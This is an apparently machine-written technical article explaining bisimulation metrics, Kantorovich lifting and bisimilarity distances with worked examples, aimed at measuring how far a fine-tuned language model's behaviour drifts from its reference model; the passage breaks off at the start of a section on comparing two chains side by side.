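# Bisimulation metrics as a measure of how far a fine-tuned language model's behaviour has moved from its reference model

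## Language models as decision processes, and what it means for two to behave identically

A bisimulation metric measures how differently two random processes behave. It assigns a distance to every pair of states, and the distance is zero exactly when they behave identically at the next step and every later step. Computer scientists developed such metrics in the late 1990s for systems that involve chance, such as telephone switches and network buffers. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, adopted them a few years later.

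A language model is a random process that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. After a model's first, general training, developers usually fine-tune it by training it further on instructions, human preferences or tasks with checkable answers. This changes the probabilities, and a bisimulation metric is one way to measure how much the model's behaviour changes as a result. A distance of zero means that two models behave identically. Two real models are almost never at distance zero, so in practice we need to know what a small distance, such as 0.01, tells us about how similarly they behave.

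### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It has a set of states and a set of actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns a numerical reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to each possible next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. *From bisimulation to representation learning via metrics* (Panangaden, 2024) defines a *policy*, the rule for choosing actions, as a probability distribution over actions for each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$.

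Rewards arrive over many steps, so comparing states means adding them up. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state on, in which a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Many bisimulation metrics also use a discount factor, which makes a difference in behaviour count for less the later it appears.

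Text generation fits this model. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) define the state as the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far (the *prefix*), the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token to the prefix. For example, if the prompt is "Is the museum open on Mondays?" and the language model picks the token "No", the next state is certain to be the prompt followed by "No". If it picks the special end-of-sequence token, the process enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where it receives no further reward. Only the end-of-sequence token is rewarded, with a single score for the whole response. Han and Hu apply no discount (in effect, $\gamma = 1$), and they don't need one because a cap on response length makes every run end.

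The transitions here contain no chance at all. A robot's wheels may slip when it drives forward, but appending a token to a text always works. All the randomness therefore lies in the policy, and the policy is the language model itself. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a model already outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000, so nobody has to build a separate policy. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

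$$\pi(y \mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Under these definitions, two models with the same vocabulary share one MDP. They have the same prefixes, token choices and transitions, and differ only in their policies.

In addition to the token-level formulation, *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stable reinforcement learning for language models, describes a coarser one that treats the whole response as a single action. This suits many training methods but is of little use here, because a process with only one step gives no way to compare how behaviour unfolds.

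### The reference policy

The *reference policy* is the model from which fine-tuning starts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference. This penalty is normally a multiple of the KL divergence, an average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, notes that practitioners watch this drift during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

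Drift also matters because fine-tuning can destroy abilities that the reference model had. Lambert describes a visual navigation experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained models on directions such as "north" and then tested them on directions such as "left". Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, cut accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. Lambert also describes later work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in which drift from the original model predicted how much a model forgot with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be perfect prediction).

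Some recent training recipes drop the penalty. Lambert lists those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among them, and says that in long tasks with tool use, the more pressing problem is drift between the model under training and the copy that generates its samples. Measuring drift from the reference model after training is still useful, because a developer who has tested that model thoroughly wants to know how many of the results carry over to the fine-tuned model.

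### Comparing two random processes

Fixing the policy of an MDP removes the choice of action and leaves a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with given probabilities. In a *labelled Markov chain*, every state also has a label, and an observer sees only the labels. Van Breugel (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances*, specifies one by a finite set of states, a finite set of labels, a function $\tau$ that gives each state a distribution over next states, and a function $\ell$ that gives each state its label. For generated text, the label of a prefix could be its last token, or something coarser such as whether the response so far contains a refusal.

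A *trace* is the sequence of labels an observer sees in one run. For example, a chain that models a single fair coin toss begins in a state labelled "start", moves to a state labelled "heads" or one labelled "tails" with probability 1/2 each, and stays there. Its two possible traces, "start, heads, heads, …" and "start, tails, tails, …", each have probability 1/2.

Now suppose that a second coin lands heads with probability 0.48 and tails with probability 0.52. The *total variation distance* between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. For a finite set of outcomes it equals half the sum of the individual differences:

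$$\|\mu-\nu\|_{TV}=\max_{E}|\mu(E)-\nu(E)|=\tfrac12\sum_{s}|\mu(s)-\nu(s)|$$

Heads has probability 0.50 under one coin and 0.48 under the other. No other event's probability differs by more, so the distance between the two coins is 0.02.

*Couplings* give another way to compute the same number. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution over pairs of outcomes whose marginals are those two distributions. For the two coins, it is a way of tossing them together, with any correlation, provided that each coin on its own still has the right odds. Tossing them independently is one coupling, but a poor one for showing that the coins are alike.

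| Joint outcome | Independent tosses | Best coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Both tails | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Fair coin heads, biased coin tails | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Fair coin tails, biased coin heads | 0.24 | 0 |
| The coins disagree | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The best coupling disagrees with probability 0.02, which equals the total variation distance. Bacci, Bacci and colleagues state in *The Behavior of Probabilistic Systems* that the total variation distance is always the least probability of disagreement over all couplings.

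### Exact bisimulation

Both tools compare distributions over outcomes without considering how similar different outcomes are. States of a process are harder to compare, because two states with different names may lead to the same behaviour from then on. Panangaden requires that an observer cannot tell behaviourally equivalent states apart, and that the states stay equivalent as they evolve.

David Park and Robin Milner worked out such an equivalence, bisimulation, for automata without probabilities around 1980. Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing*, extended it to probabilistic processes. For a labelled Markov chain, the definition starts from an equivalence relation $R$, which is just a way of sorting the states into classes. The relation is a *bisimulation* if any two related states $s$ and $t$ satisfy

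$$\ell(s)=\ell(t)\quad\text{and}\quad \tau(s)(C)=\tau(t)(C)\ \text{ for every class } C \text{ of } R,$$

where $\tau(s)(C)$ is the total probability of moving from $s$ into the class $C$. Two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates them. The definition can look circular, since deciding whether two states match requires knowing which of their successors match. In practice one proposes a sorting and then checks it.

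An example from van Breugel, with simpler names, shows how. The labels are shapes. States A and B are circles, and states C, D and E are triangles. From A the process moves to C or D with probability 1/2 each. From B it moves to E with certainty. Each triangle state moves only to itself. Propose two classes, {A, B} and {C, D, E}:

- Within each class the labels agree.
- C, D and E each move into the triangle class with probability 1 and into the circle class with probability 0, so they match one another.
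- A moves into the triangle class with probability 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and B does so with probability 1. Neither moves into the circle class.

The sorting passes every check, so A and B are bisimilar, even though A has two possible next states and B has one. They would still be bisimilar if A used the 48/52 coin instead of the fair one, because 0.48 and 0.52 also add up to 1. If D were a square, A would reach a triangle only half the time, and A and B would no longer be bisimilar. Differences in probability matter only when they change the total probability of reaching a class.

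We can also state this test using couplings. Two distributions agree on every class exactly when some coupling of them puts all its probability on related pairs, a result van Breugel credits to Jonsson and Larsen (1991). For A and B, the coupling puts probability 1/2 on the pair (C, E) and 1/2 on the pair (D, E).

Bisimulation is stricter than equality of traces, because two processes can produce the same sequences of events without being bisimilar. Panangaden gives the example of two vending machines. One takes a cup and a pound and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee. In the other, the drink is already fixed when the money goes in. Both allow the same sequences of events, but a customer who wants tea may be unable to get it from the second. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) gives a probabilistic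 example. In one process, a coin toss at the first step leads to one of two states that look alike but have different fixed endings. In the other, the toss comes a step later. Every trace has the same probability in both, but the starting states are not bisimilar, because only the second process has a state after the first step from which both endings are possible. The paper also proves that bisimilar states always produce the same sequences of observations with the same probabilities.

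Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, brought related ideas to MDPs to shrink large state spaces, and in 2003 Givan, Dean and Greig chose bisimulation as the right equivalence. Their definition uses rewards instead of labels. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they earn the same reward and move into every class of bisimilar states with the same probability. The definition doesn't include the policy. That suits a designer who has yet to find a good policy, but it is awkward for language models, because they differ only in their policies. To compare two of them, we first have to build their token probabilities into the process.

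### From equivalence to distance

The weakness of exact bisimulation is that it requires probabilities to be exactly the same. Van Breugel gives the example of someone who tosses a coin a million times, sees 485,421 heads and models the coin as 48/52. After 100 million tosses the count is 48,542,167 heads, and 48.5/51.5 looks better. If a state leads to a triangle or a square depending on the toss, its versions in the two models are not bisimilar to each other, although both describe the same coin, and neither is bisimilar to the version with a fair coin.

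Two states can also fail to be bisimilar when very little reward is at stake. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) describes a process with four states in which only one, $v$, can give a reward. If that reward is zero, all four states are bisimilar. If it is positive, however small, two states that can move to $v$ are bisimilar only if they do so with exactly equal probability. If the probabilities differ at all, the equivalence separates the two states as sharply as any other pair, even though their values may be almost identical.

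This problem can arise for language models even without fine-tuning. Han and Hu note that training systems typically use one piece of software to update a model and another to generate its text, and that the two can give different token probabilities from identical weights. They are concerned with the effect on training, but the definition of bisimulation also implies that, if the labels reveal the tokens, a model run on one piece of software can fail to be bisimilar to the same model run on the other.

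Giacalone, Jou and Smolka observed the general problem in 1990 and proposed replacing the yes-or-no equivalence with a number between 0 and 1. The right kind of number is a *pseudometric*, a distance $d$ that satisfies

$$d(s,s)=0,\qquad d(s,t)=d(t,s),\qquad d(s,u)\le d(s,t)+d(t,u).$$

Unlike an ordinary metric, a pseudometric can assign a distance of zero to two different points. We want this here because different states can be bisimilar.

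In *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems*, Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999) constructed a family of such distances and proved that they are zero if and only if the processes are bisimilar. To compare two processes, they place the state sets side by side as one larger system and measure the distance between the two starting states. Their method uses a logic whose formulas describe behaviour, such as "the next state is a triangle". Each formula has a value between 0 and 1 in each state, rather than being true or false, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in value that any formula can produce. In van Breugel's version of this distance, the state that leads to a triangle with probability 0.50 and its biased counterpart with 0.52 are 0.02 apart, although that small bias in the coin was enough to break their equivalence.

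Ferns and colleagues extended the idea to MDPs in 2004. They point out that requiring the distance to be zero exactly when two states are bisimilar is too weak on its own, since a distance of 0 for bisimilar states and 1 for all others meets the requirement but adds no information to the equivalence. So they also required the distance to vary smoothly with the rewards and transition probabilities. One of their two constructions achieves this with the Kantorovich lifting, which turns a distance between states into a distance between distributions. Van Breugel and Worrell had first used the lifting for this purpose in 2001.

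## How the metric is built from the Kantorovich lifting

Each state of a random process leads to a distribution over next states, so comparing two states means comparing two distributions. A bisimulation metric uses the Kantorovich lifting to do this. The lifting requires distances between the next states, which the metric itself is supposed to supply. Ferns and colleagues therefore started with a crude distance and recomputed it until it converged.

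### The cheapest way to move probability

They explain the lifting as a shipping problem. Take two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same states, and a distance $d$. Each state $i$ has a supply of probability $P(i)$ and a demand for probability $Q(i)$. Shipping one unit from state $i$ to state $j$ costs $d(i,j)$. The lifted distance $K(d)(P,Q)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan that meets every demand:

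$$K(d)(P,Q)=\min_{\lambda}\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}\,d(i,j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\lambda_{ij}=P(i),\quad \sum_i\lambda_{ij}=Q(j),\quad \lambda_{ij}\ge 0.$$

Here $\lambda_{ij}$ is the amount shipped from $i$ to $j$. The constraints make $\lambda$ a joint distribution with marginals $P$ and $Q$, so a shipping plan is a coupling. The lifting is the minimum expected distance between the two outcomes over all couplings.

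Suppose $P$ puts 0.7 on a state $u$ and 0.3 on a state $v$, while $Q$ puts 0.5 on each. Both put at least 0.5 on $u$ and 0.3 on $v$, so that much probability can stay in place and adds nothing to the distance. The remaining 0.2 must move from $u$ to $v$, so $K(d)(P,Q)=0.2\,d(u,v)$. Drawing one state from $P$ and one from $Q$ independently would give an expected distance of $0.5\,d(u,v)$.

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Every linear program has a companion, its dual, and when both have solutions their optimal values are equal. Ferns and colleagues start from the companion and treat the shipping problem as its dual:

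$$K(d)(P,Q)=\max_{w}\sum_i\big(P(i)-Q(i)\big)w_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_i-w_j\le d(i,j),\quad 0\le w_i\le 1.$$

In this version every state gets a score $w_i$, and the scores of two states may differ by no more than the distance between them. The aim is to find scores whose average under $P$ exceeds their average under $Q$ by as much as possible. It is easy to see that no choice of scores can beat a shipping plan, because for any plan $\lambda$

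$$\sum_i\big(P(i)-Q(i)\big)w_i=\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}(w_i-w_j)\le\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}\,d(i,j).$$

By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem, the best scores and the lowest-cost plan give the same number. Ferns and Precup state the theorem for continuous state spaces as well in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Value Functions*. In the example, giving $u$ the score $d(u,v)$ and $v$ the score 0 makes the averages $0.7\,d(u,v)$ and $0.5\,d(u,v)$, which differ by $0.2\,d(u,v)$. This equals the cost of the plan, so the plan is optimal. Any plan gives an upper bound on the lifted distance and any valid scores give a lower bound, which is useful for checking calculations.

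### When the lifted distance is zero

Under a pseudometric $d$, different states can be at distance zero. Two states belong to the same class exactly when the distance between them is zero. Ferns and colleagues prove that $K(d)(P,Q)=0$ exactly when $P(C)=Q(C)$ for every class $C$.

Shipping within a class is free. If every class has the same total probability under $P$ and $Q$, a plan can meet all the demands without any probability leaving its class, and the cost is zero. Now suppose that some class has more probability under $P$ than under $Q$. The surplus has to leave the class. With finitely many states there is a smallest distance $m>0$ from a state in $C$ to a state outside it, so the cost is at least

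$$m\,\big(P(C)-Q(C)\big)>0.$$

Bisimulation requires the same condition, that two related states have equal probability of moving into each class. In the earlier example with shapes, state A moves to one of two triangle states and state B moves to a third. If all three triangles are at distance zero from one another, the lifted distance between the two sets of transitions is also zero, even though A and B share no next state.

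### From the lifting to a metric on states

Ferns and colleagues wanted a metric that would be informative about the value of a state, and took its form from the Bellman optimality equation. This equation describes the best achievable value $V^*$ of a state as the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. It implies that, for any two states,

$$|V^*(s)-V^*(s')|\le\max_{a}\Big(|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|+\gamma\,\Big|\sum_{x}\big(P(x\mid s,a)-P(x\mid s',a)\big)V^*(x)\Big|\Big).$$

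The first term compares rewards. The second looks very much like the linear program with scores, with $V^*$ playing the part of the scores. Putting the lifting in its place gives an operator $F$, which takes one distance between states and returns another:

$$F(d)(s,s')=\max_{a}\Big(c_R\,|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|+c_T\,K(d)\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big).$$

The positive constants $c_R$ and $c_T$ weight rewards and transitions and sum to at most 1. A natural choice is $c_R=1-\gamma$ and $c_T=\gamma$. Ferns and colleagues also rescale all rewards to between 0 and 1, which keeps the distances in the same range. Because the metric takes the maximum over actions, the distance between two states is positive if even one action behaves differently in them.

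The bisimulation metric is a fixed point of $F$, a distance $d$ with $F(d)=d$. We can find it by applying $F$ repeatedly, starting from $d_0=0$, which treats all states as identical. The first application gives $d_1$, which compares only immediate rewards. The second also includes rewards one step later, and each further application adds one more step.

The distances $d_n$ never decrease as $n$ grows. Raising the cost of some shipping routes cannot make the cheapest plan cheaper, so increasing the distance we put into $F$ cannot decrease the distance that comes out. Since $d_0\le d_1$, applying $F$ repeatedly gives $d_1\le d_2$, then $d_2\le d_3$, and so on. The distances never exceed 1, so they converge, and Ferns and colleagues show that the limit is a fixed point. It is the smallest fixed point because any fixed point $e$ satisfies $d_0\le e$, and applying $F$ to both sides $n$ times gives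 $d_n\le e$, so the limit is also at most $e$.

To see how quickly this converges, suppose two distances differ by at most $\eta$ on every pair of states. The cost of any given shipping plan then changes by at most $\eta$, so the cost of the cheapest plan does too. $F$ multiplies this change by $c_T$, and taking a maximum over actions cannot enlarge it. Each round therefore multiplies the remaining error by at most $c_T$. The error starts at no more than 1, so after $n$ rounds it is at most $c_T^{\,n}$. An accuracy of 0.01 takes 44 rounds with $c_T=0.9$ and 459 with $c_T=0.99$.

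This count doesn't depend on the number of states. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, computed the metric for a small game in which a player crosses a frozen lake, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a tolerance of one in a million. A variant of the iteration that bounds the metric from above and below took 143 rounds on both a 25-cell map and a 100-cell map, although each round required far more computation on the larger map.

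The same shrinking argument shows that there is only one fixed point. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2006) uses this to start the iteration from any bounded function. After $n$ rounds, the error is at most $c^n/(1-c)$ times the change made by the first round, where $c$ is the paper's weight on transitions. The paper also leaves out the factor $c_R$ on rewards. With $c=0.9$, this makes every distance ten times as large as it would be with $c_R=0.1$, so a distance that is small on one paper's scale may not be small on another's.

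### A process with four states

The process that Ferns and colleagues used to criticise exact bisimulation is a good test case when given specific numbers. It has one action. States $u$ and $v$ each loop to themselves forever, with reward 0 in $u$ and reward 1 in $v$. States $s$ and $t$ both have reward 0, and the process moves from them to either $u$ or $v$. The probability of moving to $v$ is 0.3 from $s$ and 0.5 from $t$. Let $c_R=0.1$ and $c_T=0.9$.

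For $u$ and $v$, the rewards differ by 1 and each state moves only to itself, so the fixed-point equation is

$$d(u,v)=0.1\times 1+0.9\,d(u,v),$$

and the solution is $d(u,v)=1$, the largest distance possible. States $s$ and $t$ have equal rewards, and their transitions are the two distributions from the shipping example, with 0.2 to move from $u$ to $v$:

$$d(s,t)=0.1\times 0+0.9\times 0.2\times d(u,v)=0.18.$$

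Iterating from zero gives the same answers more slowly:

| Round | $d(u,v)$ | $d(s,t)$ | $d(s,u)$ | $d(s,v)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.163 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.034 | 0.051 | 0.220 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.110 | 0.165 | 0.486 |
| 44 | 0.990 | 0.178 | 0.267 | 0.723 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

After one round the distance between $s$ and $t$ is still zero, because their immediate rewards are equal. It becomes positive in the second round, because the distance between $u$ and $v$ is already positive after the first. The error for $u$ and $v$ after $n$ rounds is exactly $0.9^n$, so the general error bound cannot be improved for this process.

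The example also shows that the distance changes smoothly with the transition probabilities, unlike exact bisimulation. If $s$ reaches $v$ with probability $p$ and $t$ does so with probability $q$, then $d(s,t)=0.9\,|p-q|$. Changing $q$ from 0.5 to 0.301 reduces the distance to 0.0009, though the two states are still not bisimilar. The distance also depends on the size of the rewards. If the reward at $v$ is 0.01 instead of 1, and $q$ is still 0.5, then $d(u,v)$ falls to 0.01 and $d(s,t)$ to 0.0018.

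### Why distance zero means bisimilar

Ferns and colleagues prove that the fixed point is zero on exactly the bisimilar pairs, so the metric preserves the equivalence it generalises. Without this property, its smoothness would be of little use.

Suppose first that $d(s,s')=0$. Both terms in $F$ are non-negative and both weights are positive, so for every action the rewards must be equal and the lifted distance between the transitions must be zero. If the lifted distance is zero, $s$ and $s'$ have the same probability of moving into each class of states at distance zero from one another. These classes therefore meet the definition of a bisimulation, so $s$ and $s'$ are bisimilar.

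Conversely, bisimilar states are at distance zero. To show this, let $b$ be the distance that is 0 for bisimilar states and 1 for all others. If $s$ and $s'$ are bisimilar, they have equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving into each bisimilarity class, so $F(b)(s,s')=0$. For any other pair, $F(b)$ is at most $c_R+c_T\le 1$, so $F(b)\le b$ everywhere. The iteration starts at $d_0=0\le b$, and $F$ preserves order, so every later $d_n$ is also at most $b$. The limit is therefore at most $b$, which makes it zero for bisimilar states.

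Ferns and colleagues point out that a distance can pass the local test and still separate bisimilar states. The test requires two states to be at distance zero exactly when their rewards are equal and their transitions are at lifted distance zero. Suppose two states each loop to themselves with reward 0, and put them at distance 1. Their transitions are then at lifted distance 1, so the test is satisfied even though the states are bisimilar. The test guarantees only that states at distance zero are bisimilar. The discount in $F$ rules out the bad solution here, because the distance $x$ between the two states must satisfy $x=0.9x$, so $x=0$.

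### Total variation in place of the lifting

Computing the lifting means solving a linear program for every action and pair of states in every round. Total variation takes much less computation, and Ferns and colleagues used it to build a second metric. Total variation is the special case of the lifting in which any two different states are at distance 1, so it ignores how similar different states are.

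To see the effect, add two states to the example. State $x$ earns reward 0 and always moves to $s$, while $y$ earns reward 0 and always moves to $t$. The fixed-point metric gives

$$d(x,y)=0.9\times d(s,t)=0.9\times 0.18=0.162.$$

The two transitions have no next state in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and $x$ and $y$ end up 0.9 apart. Replacing 0.5 with 0.301 in $t$ reduces the fixed-point distance to 0.00081 but leaves the distance based on total variation at 0.9.

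Ferns and colleagues softened this by comparing probabilities of classes of bisimilar states:

$$\tfrac12\sum_{C}|P(C)-Q(C)|.$$

The resulting metric is zero exactly on bisimilar pairs, but it isn't continuous. The distance between $x$ and $y$ is 0 when $s$ and $t$ have exactly the same probability of reaching $v$, because they then belong to one class, but it jumps to 0.9 if the probabilities differ at all. Ferns, Castro and colleagues note this discontinuity, and also that the fixed-point metric is never larger than the class-based version, which is never larger than the one using plain total variation.

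This problem matters for text because two different prefixes never lead to the same next prefix. Appending a token to each leaves them different. When each state is a prefix, the total variation between the transitions of any two different prefixes is therefore 1, even if they differ only by an extra space and every continuation has the same probability after both. The lifting can give a small distance, or zero, because it uses the distances between the longer prefixes that follow. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the distance inside the transport term has to be the metric itself. With an unrelated fixed distance, the operator changes, and its fixed point isn't the bisimulation metric.

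Ferns and colleagues compared their two metrics on a five-by-five grid. The process moves at random to an adjacent cell, and the actions are north, south, east, west and stay. Moving south gives a reward of between 0.1 and 0.4 depending on the row, moving east gives between 0.5 and 0.59 depending on the column, and staying in the southeast corner gives 1. Otherwise the reward is zero. They used each metric to merge similar cells, starting from one seed cell. They grouped cells within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of a seed and started a new group whenever a cell was too far from all existing seeds. They repeated this for a range of tolerances and for discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

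At a discount factor of 0.1 the two metrics gave groupings of similar size, as expected when immediate rewards carry 90% of the weight. At 0.9 they behaved differently. As the tolerance grew, the total variation version jumped from merging no cells to merging the whole grid into one group. The layout of the grid probably explains much of this. Two cells more than two steps apart have no neighbour in common, so the total variation between their transitions is 1 and their distance is at least 0.9, however similar their future rewards. A tolerance large enough to merge them will merge nearly everything else. The total variation version was, however, 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. Ferns, Castro and colleagues later tested plain total variation on four other small problems and found that merging states with it gave very poor estimates of the states' values.

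### Reading the distance from two coupled runs

The fixed-point equation gives the metric one step at a time, but there is also a way to read the number from whole runs of the process. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, consider processes without a choice of action. They run two processes side by side, couple the random draws at each step, and add up the differences in reward, discounted by how late they occur. The bisimulation metric with $c_R=1-\gamma$ and $c_T=\gamma$ is the smallest expected total that any such coupling can achieve:

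$$d(s,s')=\min\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}(1-\gamma)\,|r(X_k)-r(Y_k)|\right],\qquad X_0=s,\ Y_0=s'.$$

Under the best coupling for $s$ and $t$ in the example, both runs land in the same state with probability 0.8 and agree forever after. With probability 0.2, one run lands in $u$ and the other in $v$, and their rewards then differ by 1 at every step. This adds $0.1\times(0.9+0.81+\dots)=0.9$ to the total. The expected total is $0.2\times 0.9=0.18$, as before.

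Ferns and Precup show that, when there are actions to choose, the metric is the optimal value of a new MDP whose states are pairs of the original states and whose reward is the difference between the two original rewards, scaled by $1-c$, where $c$ is the discount factor of the metric. Pérez describes the same structure as a worst-case problem in which one side picks the actions to make the rewards differ as much as possible, and the other picks the couplings to keep the runs together. So an action counts towards the distance even if no sensible policy would take it.

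### The bisimilarity distance

Generated text always has labels, such as its tokens, but often no reward. Computer scientists who verify probabilistic systems mostly use a version of the metric that needs only labels and has no discount. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, define this *bisimilarity distance* $\delta$ for a labelled Markov chain as the least fixed point of

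$$\Delta(d)(s,t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\ell(s)\ne\ell(t),\\[2pt] K(d)\big(\tau(s),\tau(t)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Two states with different labels are as far apart as possible, and the distance between two states with the same label is the distance between their transitions. As with the reward-based metric, $\delta$ is a pseudometric and is zero exactly for bisimilar states.

The definition has to specify the least fixed point because the argument for a unique fixed point fails without a discount. Two states with the same label that loop to themselves only have to satisfy $d(s,t)=d(s,t)$, which is true of any number. The function that gives 1 to every pair, including a state paired with itself, is also a fixed point of $\Delta$. Iterating from zero avoids these solutions because it introduces a positive distance only where two labels differ.

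After $n$ rounds starting from zero, the value for $s$ and $t$ is the lowest probability, over all step-by-step couplings, that the two runs differ in label within their first $n$ states. In the limit, $\delta(s,t)$ is the lowest probability that they ever differ in label. Fatmi and colleagues state this as an exact equality, where the minimum is over rules that choose a coupling for each pair of states.

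Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, give a small example. Somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and somebody else does the same with a coin that lands tails with probability 5/8. The best coupling of a single toss gives tails for both with probability 1/2, heads for both with probability 3/8, and different results with probability 1/8. If both coins land heads, the two people are back where they started. The distance therefore satisfies

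$$\delta=\tfrac18+\tfrac38\,\delta,$$

so $\delta=1/5$. This is more than the 1/8 by which the coins differ on one toss, because the runs may get several chances to separate.

At each step, the coupling can depend on what has happened in both runs so far, but not on what will happen later. This is why the distance can be positive even when both processes give every trace the same probability, as in the two processes of Castro and colleagues that toss a coin one step apart. Whatever the coupling does at the first step, the later toss disagrees half the time with the ending that the earlier toss fixed, so the distance is 1/2. If the coupling could depend on the later toss, it could choose the matching branch at the start, and the runs would never differ.

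To compare the two metrics on the four-state process, we use the reward of each state as its label. States $u$ and $v$ are again at distance 1, and $s$ and $t$ are at distance 0.2, the probability that coupled runs reach different labels. The reward-based metric gave 0.18 for $s$ and $t$ because it discounts a difference that appears one step later by a factor of 0.9. The label-based distance can be discounted too. *On the Metric-based Approximate Minimization of Markov Chains* (2018) does this with a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which turns the distance into a discounted probability of reaching different labels. With $\lambda=0.9$, the distance between $s$ and $t$ is also 0.18. Castiglioni, Gebler and Tini (2016), in *Logical Characterization of Bisimulation Metrics*, explain that with a factor of 1, differences count no matter how many steps pass before they can be observed.

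The two metrics can be much further apart than 0.18 and 0.2. If we add twenty identical steps before both $s$ and $t$, the reward-based distance between the new starting states is $0.18\times 0.9^{20}\approx 0.022$, while the bisimilarity distance is still 0.2. If we instead change the reward at $v$ from 1 to 0.01 in the original example, the reward-based distance between $s$ and $t$ falls to 0.0018, but the bisimilarity distance stays at 0.2 because the labels of $u$ and $v$ still differ.

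## Turning a distance between states into a distance between two models

The metric of Ferns and colleagues sets the distance between two states by the action for which they differ most, regardless of the policy in use. Fine-tuning a language model changes only its policy, so the distances between states stay the same.

Suppose the reference model answers the prompt "Is the museum open on Mondays?" with "No" with probability 0.9 and "Yes" with probability 0.1, while for the fine-tuned model these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Both models start from the same prefix, so the distance between their starting states is zero under any pseudometric. The distance is also zero if each model gets its own copy of the MDP and the copies are placed side by side, as Pérez does to compare two MDPs, because the copies are identical and every prefix is bisimilar to its counterpart. This would be true even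 if one model refused every request and the other refused none.

### What the standard metric measures instead

The standard metric bounds the difference in optimal value between two states. This is useful for planning, but it can be a poor guide to behaviour under a particular policy. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, describes two states that both have an optimal value of $10K$ when $\gamma=0.9$, where $K$ is the reward for the best action, which is $a$ in one state and $b$ in the other. The metric compares $a$ with $a$ and $b$ with $b$, so it puts the states $10K$ apart, although an optimal policy does equally well from both.

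The distance can also be too small, as Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) point out in *MICo*. For example, let two states $x$ and $y$ each loop to themselves. Action $a$ earns 1 in $x$ and 0 in $y$, while action $b$ earns 10 in $x$ and 9 in $y$. The rewards differ by 1 under either action, so with $\gamma=0.9$ and no weight on rewards the distance is $1/(1-0.9)=10$. A policy that picks $b$ in $x$ and $a$ in $y$ earns 10 at every step from $x$ and nothing from $y$, so the values are 100 and 0, and the gap between them is ten times the distance.

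The same thing can happen with text. If a scorer ignores spacing, any continuation earns the same score after the museum prompt as after a copy with an extra space, so the two prefixes are bisimilar. A model may still answer them differently. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023) note in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* that bisimilar states can behave differently under a given policy, and that states can behave identically under a policy without being bisimilar. The second case occurs when the states differ only after an action that the policy never takes.

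There are three ways to build the two models' probabilities into the process:

| Construction | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Two chains side by side | Two models, a prompt or a distribution of prompts, and labels or rewards | The distance between the two starting states |
| User messages as actions | Two models, a set of permitted messages, and labels or rewards | The distance under the worst choice of messages |
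| A metric between two MDPs | Two MDPs with rewards and a discount factor | A distance for every pair of states, one from each MDP |

### Two chains side by side

Castro's remedy for the maximum over actions is to average over the actions that a policy actually takes. Under a policy $\pi$, each state has an expected reward and a single distribution over next states:

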